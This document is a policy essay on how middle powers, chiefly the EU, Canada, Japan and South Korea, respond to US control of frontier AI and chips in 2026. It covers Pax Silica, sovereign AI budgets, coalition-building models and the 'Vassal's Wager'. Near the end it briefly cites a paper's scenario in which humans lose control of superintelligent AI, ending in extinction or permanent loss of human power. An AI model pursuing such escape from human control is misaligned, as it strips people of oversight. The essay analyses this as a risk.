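The European Commission, the EU's executive, won the doubters over with written guarantees, listed in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The declaration would not be legally binding, and the EU would keep its freedom to regulate and its own export controls. The Commission would also report to the member states regularly and seek their guidance. Some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them, so France had asked for a firmer reference to European unity, and the Commission promised to maintain it.

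These negotiations were over before Anthropic received its letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | EU ambassadors approve joining, without discussion |
| 8 June | Date set for ministers to adopt the decision without debate |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 23 June | The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece sign |
| 25 June | The summit takes place and the Commission announces its signature |

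The first two dates come from Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026), and the date of signing comes from RANE (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Given these dates, fear of losing Anthropic's models cannot explain why the EU decided to join. Germany and the Netherlands also signed individually, and both had supported EU entry before the cut-off.

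The cut-off could still have changed the outcome, because the EU had 11 days to delay its signature. France had been warning for weeks about dependence on the United States, and the cut-off was a strong example of the risk, but the EU signed anyway. This is only modest evidence that a short cut-off does not drive allies away, because governments rarely reopen a decision within two weeks when it took months to negotiate.

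The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites more resilient silicon supply chains, better coordination among trusted allies, and new opportunities for European business as reasons for signing, but does not mention the cut-off. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the mandate from member states was crucial because the EU had to secure its semiconductors, according to Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026).

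Critics objected both to what the EU had joined and to how it had made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, complained that the European Parliament had not debated the move beforehand and that nobody had published an assessment of its likely effects.

### Fear, a cheap signal, dependence or China

Some governments may have joined because they feared losing access to American AI, but the declaration offers very little protection against that. Its signatories say only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and the text does not define a trusted partner. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel had all signed in December, and their citizens still lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else's. A government that signed on 23 June could hope for a warning next time, but it had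 no good reason to expect an exemption.

The evidence of fear is better for chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed sorting countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips, which would have limited access for some EU members. President Trump withdrew the plan before it took effect. In June 2026 the Commission told member states that it was joining on the understanding that a joint EU–US statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. It also planned to ask Washington to confirm that no export restrictions would apply. Fear of losing access therefore played some part, but that fear was about chips rather than models and predated the June 2026 cutoff.

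Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, regards signing as an easy signal that binds no one. The text supports this view best, since a state can sign and change nothing, and the membership list suggests that several have done so. Chile sells more to China than to any other country, and Kazakhstan has a long border with both China and Russia. Neither would be likely to join a grouping that required it to give up trade with China. Attending China's Belt and Road summits was a similarly weak sign of alignment.

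Membership has led to more domestic opposition in some countries than in others. The Philippines agreed to host the first of the economic security zones that the United States hopes to establish in partner countries. In November, tens of thousands of people there protested against the planned industrial hub, which would cover about 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). The declaration obliges no member to accept such a project, and the Philippines did so in a later agreement.

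Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, sees a danger of deeper one-sided dependence. Some of the declaration's wording supports his concern. It encourages members to build a shared set of trusted AI developers and vendors, and in the version printed at the launch, members also aim to keep "entities of concern" from controlling data networks. A country that followed both suggestions would rule out most Chinese suppliers, leaving mainly American ones at the frontier. In Hirschman's terms, giving up the alternative would make a stoppage more harmful to that country.

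This argument is weaker for the EU, for two reasons. First, the commitment to reduce "excessive dependencies" could apply to dependence on the United States as easily as to dependence on China. The Commission seems to have read it that way, since just before signing it adopted measures to increase demand for European-made chips and keep the most sensitive government cloud services within Europe. Second, the EU's trade deal with Washington does more to tie Europe to American suppliers. Under that deal, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

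The United States also depends on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML dominates the production of the machines that make advanced chips. But withholding those machines would take effect more slowly than cutting off AI models. A developer can switch off a model in hours, while chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe weakens its position by having no cohesive semiconductor policy. The institute adds that American strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

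Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own, which increased the pressure on Brussels to bring in everyone else. The Commission urged governments to sign as a bloc, and Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington. Joining together was partly a way to keep Washington from dealing with them one at a time, as Prussia had done to its advantage with its future customs partners. So the EU joined the US-led group partly to bargain with the United States, which is close to what Schroeder called a pact of restraint.

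The last explanation is that members were balancing against China. This fits the American purpose and much of the launch version, which refers to non-market practices and "state-backed overcapacity". China's limits on rare-earth exports in 2025 had also given manufacturers everywhere a reason to look for other suppliers. Japan and Australia, which already saw China as a military threat, probably did sign to balance against it.

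It explains the EU's entry less well. European governments argued mostly about their own autonomy and about relations with Washington, and the Commission's announcement did not mention China. The declaration also does not require members to refuse any sales to China.

The evidence best supports a mixture of these explanations for the EU. It wanted secure access to American chips and did not want Washington to deal with its members separately, and it gave up little by joining because the text was not binding. The EU was hedging, since it signed while pursuing its own sovereignty package and continuing to trade with China. Unlike the UAE, it had not bandwagoned with the United States in AI.

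### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second, more specific text at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity calls on members to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge, especially where they could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy and the digital platforms that connect them. Helberg told the Financial Times that the main advance was that members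 now accepted shared responsibility for securing all this. Members also agreed to work together against economic coercion.

Five working groups are to cover innovation policy, AI adoption in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Members have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

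American funding is uncertain too. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The official listing for the cargo-checking project in Panama gave its total funding as $0, although the State Department had described a commitment of up to $50 million. The department may have filled in the listing wrongly, but members cannot yet count on much American money in return for their cooperation.

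Only ten governments signed, although by then at least 25 states and the EU's institutions had signed the original declaration or taken part in the grouping. The ten were the seven founders and the three countries that joined at the start of 2026. Given the event's name, Washington may not have invited some later members, such as Argentina and Kazakhstan.

The EU was supposed to sign the declaration on AI supply chain security. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese account based on reports by Euronews and the Financial Times, gives two reasons why it did not. The first is that member states authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and the Commission could not get permission to sign within four days.

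Second, some governments thought the definitions of "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" were too broad. They wanted objective criteria, because a vague definition could let Washington press them to adopt new restrictions in the name of supply-chain security. The two sides also disagreed about the word "superintelligence", which the Trump administration wanted in the text. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood it to mean artificial intelligence, the term its own law uses. The published declaration has a footnote to that effect for "some participants", so the drafters accommodated the EU even though it was not there to sign.

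In November the EU bargained over definitions in the second declaration and won at least one change. If the events of June had frightened it into following Washington, it would likely have signed quickly. Its members were more careful about this declaration than about the first, probably because they expected it to lead to actual restrictions.

Washington expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within the week. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted only nine partners and called them an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. Qatar, one of the nine, had received American approval for a large number of chips two days earlier. Other governments could easily conclude that the chips were a reward, though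 the timing does not prove it.

A common list of technologies to withhold from China would test members much harder than either declaration has. The Netherlands, for example, would have to decide how much of ASML's business in China it was willing to give up.

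## Attempts to build an AI coalition independent of the leader

Several governments that signed the American declarations on AI were also paying for AI that Washington would find harder to switch off. Such projects are called sovereign AI, which means a government's effort to gain full or partial control of the AI its country relies on. A country that does this alone is usually hedging. No counter-coalition existed by December 2026, since one would have to pool chips, money and researchers. Cooperation among the middle powers, states with real wealth and capacity that cannot match the United States or China in AI alone, had gone about as far as sharing a supercomputer programme.

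### Canada looks for partners

Canada has done a lot to recruit partners, which is surprising because it sends about 70% of its goods exports to the United States, a larger share than Bulgaria sent to Germany in 1938. But President Trump had repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state, and few other allies had heard anything like that.

In his Davos speech of January 2026, Mark Carney argued that a country negotiating alone with a much stronger one does so from weakness. On AI, he wanted Canada to work with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the hyperscalers being the largest cloud companies. The next month, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to cover secure computing, AI research and training. It rests on a declaration of intent, so it doesn't oblige either government to spend anything.

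At the Canada–EU summit in Montréal on 30 October, Carney and the EU's leaders launched an "Alliance for the Future" with more than twenty new measures and began working out how Canada could become the EU's first associate member, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). In Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026), the two sides promised to work together on the foundations of AI, including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure".

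Most of this was still on paper. Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, counted only three technology measures that had got past the proposal stage:

- a digital trade agreement, which the two sides had finished negotiating but not brought into force
- a pact between their competition authorities
- Canada's entry into the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which pools money for supercomputers

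Only the last of these adds to anyone's computing power. It gives Canadian researchers and companies access to JUPITER, a German supercomputer that is among the most powerful in the world and runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Scott argues that to go much further, the partners would have to invest perhaps tens of billions of dollars and accept some of each other's rules.

### Budgets and chips

The EU has the largest public programme of the group. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. It opened the tender for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the public money at up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and the private money the EU hopes to attract at €20 billion or more. The first sites are unlikely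 to operate before mid-2028.

Japan is focusing on AI for robots. Its government selected Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to develop models that can interpret and act in factories, hospitals and transport systems. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are taking part. Around fiscal year 2028, Noetra plans to have a model that handles many kinds of data, followed by one designed for robotics around 2030.

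South Korea set up a competition in which groups of companies build general-purpose models with public support and the government eliminates the weakest groups. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's biggest internet company, partly because Naver's model contained a component from Alibaba. The results are good for the money. By the South Korean government's count, the country produced eight of the world's notable models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, and added four more in the first half of 2026. None of them matches the best American or Chinese models.

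| Project | Money | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private hoped for (about $35 billion together) | Several years from 2026 | Not yet chosen, probably mostly American |
| Noetra and related work in Japan | Reportedly about ¥1 trillion ($6 billion) from the government | Five years | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips |
| South Korea's model competition | About ₩530 billion ($390 million) at its launch | To 2027 | Mostly Nvidia |
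| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | More than $700 billion in capital spending | 2026 alone | Nvidia and their own designs |

At their 2026 rate, the five American companies spend as much as the whole gigafactory budget in about 18 days. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because much of their spending serves customers around the world, and a project that mainly trains models needs less. Noetra's cluster would still have fewer than the 35,000 chips that the US government licensed for G42 in a single decision, though Noetra's chips are a newer generation.

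The projects' reliance on American chips limits how independent they can be. Washington could refuse export licences for the next generation of chips, or delay them as it did for Gulf buyers. South Korea disqualified a model for containing foreign parts but could not apply the same rule to the hardware. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, also relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. These projects protect their countries much better against another cut-off of American models than against the loss of American chips.

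### What the United States needs from its allies

The United States also depends on its allies, because nobody can make advanced AI chips without equipment and materials from Europe and East Asia. The last column below gives rough estimates of how long the United States would need to replace its allies as suppliers.

| Input | Main suppliers | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, the only commercial maker | Perhaps a decade |
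| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss of Germany, ASML's only supplier | About as long |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, then Micron of the United States | Two to four years, to build factories |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and silicon wafers | Mostly Japanese companies | Months for some, years for the purest grades |

Two recent cases suggest that some restricted technologies are much easier to replace than others. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Within months, Korean companies found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, a cleaning chemical, but they kept buying the most advanced light-sensitive chemicals from Japanese firms. China has had much more trouble building its own EUV machines, which it has never been allowed to buy. Reuters reported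 in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips. The United States would probably develop the machines faster, since it could hire from ASML and already makes some of the parts.

Using this leverage would be risky, partly because it would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt the United States. ASML ships most of its EUV machines to those two countries, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix make chips and memory for American customers. To deprive Nvidia of chips, the Netherlands would have to block machine sales to TSMC. TSMC would still have its existing machines, so Nvidia's supply might not fall much for a year or more.

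Washington could also respond with restrictions of its own. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the company's EUV machines, and American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Brookings expects that even a carefully presented coalition would face threats over chip licences, cloud contracts, tariffs and security ties. Threats to security ties would worry Japan and South Korea most because American troops help defend them.

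Using the leverage would also weaken it. A customer that has been cut off once will pay a lot for a second supplier, as South Korea did for hydrogen fluoride. China's limits on rare-earth exports won it a truce in 2025, but China doesn't need American protection, and it could stop a much larger share of the world's supply at short notice.

Brookings concludes that middle powers should not treat these positions as weapons at all, and should rely on both sides knowing the damage a rupture would do. This seems right for ordinary disputes, but it doesn't address what middle powers should do if Washington refuses them chips, the case that most worries people who want a shared frontier model.

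### A frontier model of their own

Some researchers think middle powers could build a competitive model by pooling their resources. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a memo by Yoshua Bengio and others, argues that Europe and its partners could probably assemble enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years. It adds that staying at the frontier after that would probably take much more investment.

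In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimated that the whole effort would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters and industries, such as cheaper electricity | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
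| Renting or taking over computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American coding agents at the start | $3 billion |

The data centres would use about as much power as the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Leicht presents the figures as educated guesses, and some are loose. He allows about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years at the top of that range comes to less than $5 billion. Errors like this matter little because the total depends mostly on the price of chips and how many a frontier model needs. He has since estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion.

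The sum is large but affordable. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce about $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be around 0.5% of that. Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025. Treasuries would be reluctant mainly because the project might fail and would have no obvious way to earn the money back.

Coalition members would also have to stay united for years while Washington tried to separate them. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, because they depend on the United States for security and could get good terms on their own. He also doubts that Britain would refuse if Washington offered it huge data centres and an exemption from export controls. Prussia broke up the Middle German Commercial Union in much this way. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most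 of their money, staff and facilities at the start, in a form they cannot take back.

The coalition would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington would have an obvious reason to block the sale. If it kept a frontier model from foreigners, it would hardly want them to have the chips to build one. Leicht proposes what he calls a coercion shield, in which the coalition would respond to a block by cutting off the lithography machines and materials that American companies need. The coalition would ask only that existing sales continue, which is easier to grant than a change in American policy, and Nvidia would have good reason to argue the coalition's case in Washington.

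This is a better use of the leverage than a general threat, but it depends on memory from South Korea, which Leicht does not expect to join. Without South Korea, the coalition would rely mainly on ASML's machines. A halt in chip deliveries would hurt the project at once, long before a halt in machine deliveries hurt Nvidia.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. He argues that second-best models will not be good enough if Washington withholds the best ones, and that countries might as well import if it does not. This leaves out cases in between, such as June 2026, when a developer a few months behind could have covered much of what users lost. Leicht nearly makes this point in *Import Imperatives*, where he suggests that European allies could keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback.

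He also says that governments will probably not build the full project. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing. The worry is fair, because a finance minister who hears that anything less than $500 billion is not enough could easily decide to spend nothing.

### A smaller coalition built on public purchasing

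Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four less drastic strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Brookings combines specialising with sharing sovereignty. It proposes that middle powers work together on projects that need scale, such as large training runs, and concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and defence. Buyers in these sectors care about who controls a system and which country's laws apply to it, so a supplier does not have to be the cheapest. This matters because China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and nobody is likely to beat it on price.

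The most practical part of the plan is public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1% of that to AI from coalition suppliers, the suppliers could count on €20 billion in orders a year, twice the public money in the whole gigafactory tender. Companies could borrow against those orders, and early use would give them data to improve their products. Governments could do this without agreeing on a new tax or common debt, but they would have to get round trade rules that limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, probably by using the security exceptions.

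Airbus, an encouraging European precedent, had binding orders from airlines and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a project for a European cloud, is a discouraging precedent. It had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The Canada–Germany alliance and most of the Montréal measures look more like Gaia-X so far.

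Brookings thinks a credible version of its plan would also need several hundred billion dollars over several years, whereas European and national programmes can now provide tens of billions. Unlike Leicht's project, the plan centres on Japan and South Korea, because they have the factories, robots and memory chips it needs. These two countries have the most to contribute, but they may be among the hardest to recruit because they rely heavily on American protection.

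### Integration or vassalage

Leicht's preferred strategy is to tie American AI companies closely to America's allies. *Import Imperatives* proposes long-term agreements between governments and several American developers, and distinguishes three risks. A supplier may raise its prices, a risk that a country can limit by making it easy to switch suppliers. It may ration its computing power during a shortage, and having data centres in several places helps with this. It may also cut the country off altogether. No contract fully prevents that, and countries can't stockpile AI capability like oil, so Leicht recommends some secure national computing and a weaker model in reserve.

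Countries would offer, among other things, to host data centres for American developers, who are short of sites and electricity and would like to depend less on one country's politics. The data centres would have to be built quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht gave 18 to 24 months as a realistic target for a large one. His later essay *Alliance Engine* proposes that European manufacturers also combine their data and expertise with American models, so that each side would need the other too much to cheat it.

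The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would be a disaster. She is a leading figure in EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, October 2026) argues that it would merely move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. Caffarra objects even to the term "middle power", which she says casts Europe as a supplicant. EuroStack had earlier criticized a Foreign Policy article on similar grounds.

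Caffarra's economic argument in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) is that the gains from a partnership go to whoever has more bargaining power, and that bargaining power depends on what each side could do without the other. After the deal, a factory that has built its processes around one company's model, on that company's computers, can no longer leave easily. Contracts do not solve this, because circumstances change and courts can rarely enforce the original bargain for long.

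Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a manufacturer and an open-weight model is worth 80. The American supplier can charge up to 20 more than the open-weight model costs. Once the manufacturer has integrated the American model, switching would cost it 50 in the first year, so the supplier can charge up to 70 more without improving its product.

Caffarra's main evidence is Europe's experience with search engines and app stores. European businesses built on American platforms believing the dependence was mutual, but with two app stores and about two million apps, each app maker depended on the stores far more than the stores depended on it. Large manufacturers are in a stronger position because there are few of them, and an AI company cannot easily replace a maker of advanced machine tools. The mutual dependence Leicht describes is therefore more plausible for Siemens or ASML than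 for the thousands of smaller firms that make up most of European industry.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht conceded part of the political case against integration, writing that no interdependence truly binds an American administration like the current one. If so, deals with American companies give some protection against those companies but little against Washington.

Caffarra's own alternative also has a weakness, because it would still depend on foreign models and chips. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the American frontier. The best of these models are Chinese, and their developers could stop releasing new ones. Europe could keep the copies it already had, but they would become outdated. The data centres would also run on Nvidia chips for years, no matter who owned the buildings.

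The disagreement depends largely on how good the alternatives will be. If open-weight models stay a few months behind the frontier, European companies will have a workable alternative, so they will need special access less and can bargain hard for it. If the gap widens, as Leicht expects, refusing to integrate will hurt them more every year, but so will being at the mercy of their supplier. Neither side has a good reason to object to two precautions that help a manufacturer in either case, which are keeping its data in a form that another model can use and testing a replacement before it needs one.

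### The draft letter and China's organisation

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. One of them, Kazakhstan, had joined Pax Silica a month earlier and is the only country known to belong to both. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and it has long tried to keep on good terms with Russia, China and the West, so joining both groups was ordinary hedging.

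Washington reacted badly. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on "AI opportunity" in June. According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment, warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and rules out joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when or whether Washington would send it, and the State Department declined to comment.

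The Pax Silica declaration contains no such rule, which Stanciuc describes as the gap the letter was meant to close. The letter would therefore have turned a loose statement of aims into an exclusive membership after countries had signed. It would also have broken the understanding on which the EU had joined.

The draft does not mention China, so Brookings worries that Washington could call a coalition of its own allies "duplicative", such as one building a shared European and Japanese model. It thinks this should concern Tokyo, Seoul, Berlin and Brussels more than the choice between America and China. The wording allows that reading, but Kazakhstan's membership of the Chinese organisation prompted the letter, and American conduct since then suggests a narrower aim. Canada and the EU announced their alliance at the end of October, and two weeks later Washington still wanted the EU to sign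 the San Francisco Declaration. However, the Montréal measures were too small to provoke Washington much, so they are a weak test of how it would treat a serious rival project.

A government that wants to depend less on the United States would find the Chinese organisation a poor substitute for an independent coalition, since China would be by far its strongest member. But the option of joining could still give that government leverage with Washington. The Zollverein's members won a concession from Prussia in 1853 because Austria had offered a rival customs plan, without any of them leaving. Kazakhstan may hope for something similar, and the letter suggests that Washington would rather prevent such bargaining.

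### When joining a coalition pays

An illustrative calculation shows why governments that would all benefit from a coalition may still not join one. Suppose a state that joins gains *b* if the coalition succeeds and loses *c* in punishment from the leader if it fails, while a state that stays with the leader gets 0. If the probability of success is *p*, joining gives a state *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

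With *b* = 2 and *c* = 6, the state joins only if the coalition's probability of success is above 75%. A coalition could therefore be more likely than not to succeed and still attract no state with these stakes.

| Situation | *b* | *c* | Probability of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| A stockpile of chips halves the punishment | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Open-weight models halve the punishment and also halve the gain | 1 | 3 | 75% |
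| The leader pays 1 to states that stay with it | 2 | 6 | 87.5% |

A state with a stockpile of chips can keep its hospitals and power grid running while it looks for other suppliers. Brookings recommends that coalition members buy such reserves together. The protection fades as the chips age, so members would have to keep replacing them, and would have to buy them from Nvidia before any quarrel began.

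Open-weight models reduce the harm of a cut-off. They also reduce what a state gains from joining a coalition that builds another one, because the state can download such a model without joining. In the example, the two effects cancel exactly. In practice, the gain might fall by more than the punishment, and then good free models would make a coalition less likely even though they made each country safer.

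The last row corresponds to Leicht's worry about Britain. A reward for loyalty raises the required probability, and the leader can limit the reward to one or two members that the others cannot do without.

Binding pledges instead raise the coalition's probability of success. Suppose the coalition needs five members and each has a 90% chance of staying to the end. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay is 0.9^5, or about 59%. This is well below the 75% needed to justify joining, so a careful government would stay out even though each member will probably keep its word. If pledges raise each member's reliability to 95%, the chance that all five stay rises to about 77%, and joining becomes worthwhile.

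Leicht suggests making members forfeit their investment if they leave. Suppose each has put in 2. A member that leaves then loses 2 instead of nothing, so it does better to stay as long as success is more than 50% likely, and the coalition can survive a lot of bad news. The deposit gives a state no direct reason to join, because the state gives up the option of leaving without a loss. It helps only by making the other members more likely to stay.

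Real governments would not decide independently, because Washington could press them all at once and one departure would encourage the next. The number of indispensable members therefore matters. If there were three instead of five, each 90% reliable, the chance that all stay would already be 73%, and a small further improvement would be enough. Brookings similarly proposes starting with a few governments and companies around Noetra's existing work and admitting others later.

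## Whether a coalition could form if one state pulled far ahead in AI

A coalition needs time to form, and AI could shorten the time available by making the leader's economy grow much faster than the others. Suppose the leader produces 30% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. It would outproduce all other countries combined in about 3.6 years. If it grew by 6% a year instead, this would take about 30 years. If states holding half of the remaining output joined the leader, its side would immediately have 65% of world output.

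| Leader's yearly growth | Time until it outproduces everyone else | Time until it outproduces its opponents, if half the rest stay neutral | Time it spends between a third and 45% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30 years | 5.4 years | 17 years |
| 15% | 7.7 years | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 3.6 years | 8 months | 2.1 years |

States help the leader a lot just by staying neutral. At 30% growth, the leader would pass its remaining opponents within eight months even if no state joined it. The last column uses the range in which other states combine against a leader on Fiammenghi's security curve. That curve refers to military capabilities, so the comparison is rough, but at 30% growth this stage lasts about two years. By comparison, the EU and India took almost 19 years to conclude a trade agreement.

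No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for several years, and new wealth takes time to turn into weapons. The leader's growth would also help some other countries, especially those with access to its AI. Suppose the leader grows by 30% a year, and a country with a third of its output joins it and grows by 15%. After five years, that country's economy has doubled but is only 18% the size of the leader's. If it had stayed out and grown by 3%, the figure would be about 10%. Joining leaves the country better off than staying out, but weaker relative to the leader than when it joined, so a lot depends on how the leader treats it later.

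### The Vassal's Wager

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* explains that smaller states may fall behind if they do not adopt American or Chinese AI, but that adopting it gives a foreign supplier power over them.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) warns that middle powers may end up joining a leader they cannot control. In what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes its ally wins the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

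The paper makes the strong assumptions that no international agreement stops dangerous AI and that AI eventually does most of the work of improving AI. In its model, the state with the best AI then improves it fastest, so its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome every other state. Access to AI outweighs the other things that usually decide how states fare.

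The race between the superpowers can end in three ways. One superpower may come to dominate the world. A superpower that sees it is losing may attack the leader's AI programme and start a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, which would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding supplies, but according to the paper, the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years.

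Joining the leader benefits a weaker state only if the leader develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war, and then respects the independence of an ally that can no longer resist it. If each of these four conditions had a 75% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 32%.

This is a good argument that the wager is dangerous, but a weaker one that a single state should refuse it. A war between superpowers or a loss of control would harm neutral countries too. Joining mainly affects which superpower wins and how the winner treats the country that joined. A government could accept the whole analysis and still join, because it cannot stop the race alone and would rather be the winner's ally than a bystander.

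The assumption that the leader's advantage can only grow is easier to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some analysts expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived. They also judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes much less detailed predictions for the case where AI progress levels off, but it still predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies.

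### Selling help for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a plan in 2026 for middle powers that want to join the United States on better terms. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could lead, for example, to one economy producing 99% of world output. Even at 30% growth, the leader in the illustration above would need about 23 years to reach that share. The United States still cannot be sure of beating China, and it needs chips, machines and diplomatic support from its allies to do so. Forethought wants these allies to help in return for continued access to frontier AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

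Allies could make themselves harder to cut off by hosting data centres, adopting AI so widely that developers would lose many customers if they withdrew service, or buying large stakes in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Forethought does not recommend that they build their own frontier models, because it doubts they could catch up.

Access to American AI might be enough to keep other states prosperous. AI creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Competition between developers could also keep prices down. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google close behind. This competition makes it harder for one supplier to overcharge, but it doesn't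 protect customers if the US government restricts access.

Forethought therefore wants middle powers to have an alternative to American AI, and China is the only other supplier of near-frontier AI. If Washington refused them access, Forethought argues, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. It concedes that governments would not consider anything close to this today.

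A threat to supply China is least believable from the countries with the most to sell. Taiwan would be strengthening the state that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. The Netherlands could make the threat more plausibly, but the strength of the threat would still depend on how far China trails the United States in AI. If Chinese models are only months behind, they are a good substitute for American ones, but access to American models is then worth less. If they are years behind, China has little to offer in return, though the threat could still worry Washington because more chips would help China catch up.

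Forethought raises some objections to its own plan. Stronger middle powers might make war more likely or make dangerous technologies harder to control, and governments that become aware of superintelligence might speed up its arrival.

### An agreement to stop superintelligence

In a later proposal by the researchers who described the Vassal's Wager, middle powers would refuse it together by making a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. No superpower would need to join at the start.

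Members would put pressure on countries outside the agreement in stages:

- They would stop exporting AI chips and related technology to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
- As a country pursued more dangerous research, they would move to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
- In extreme cases they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

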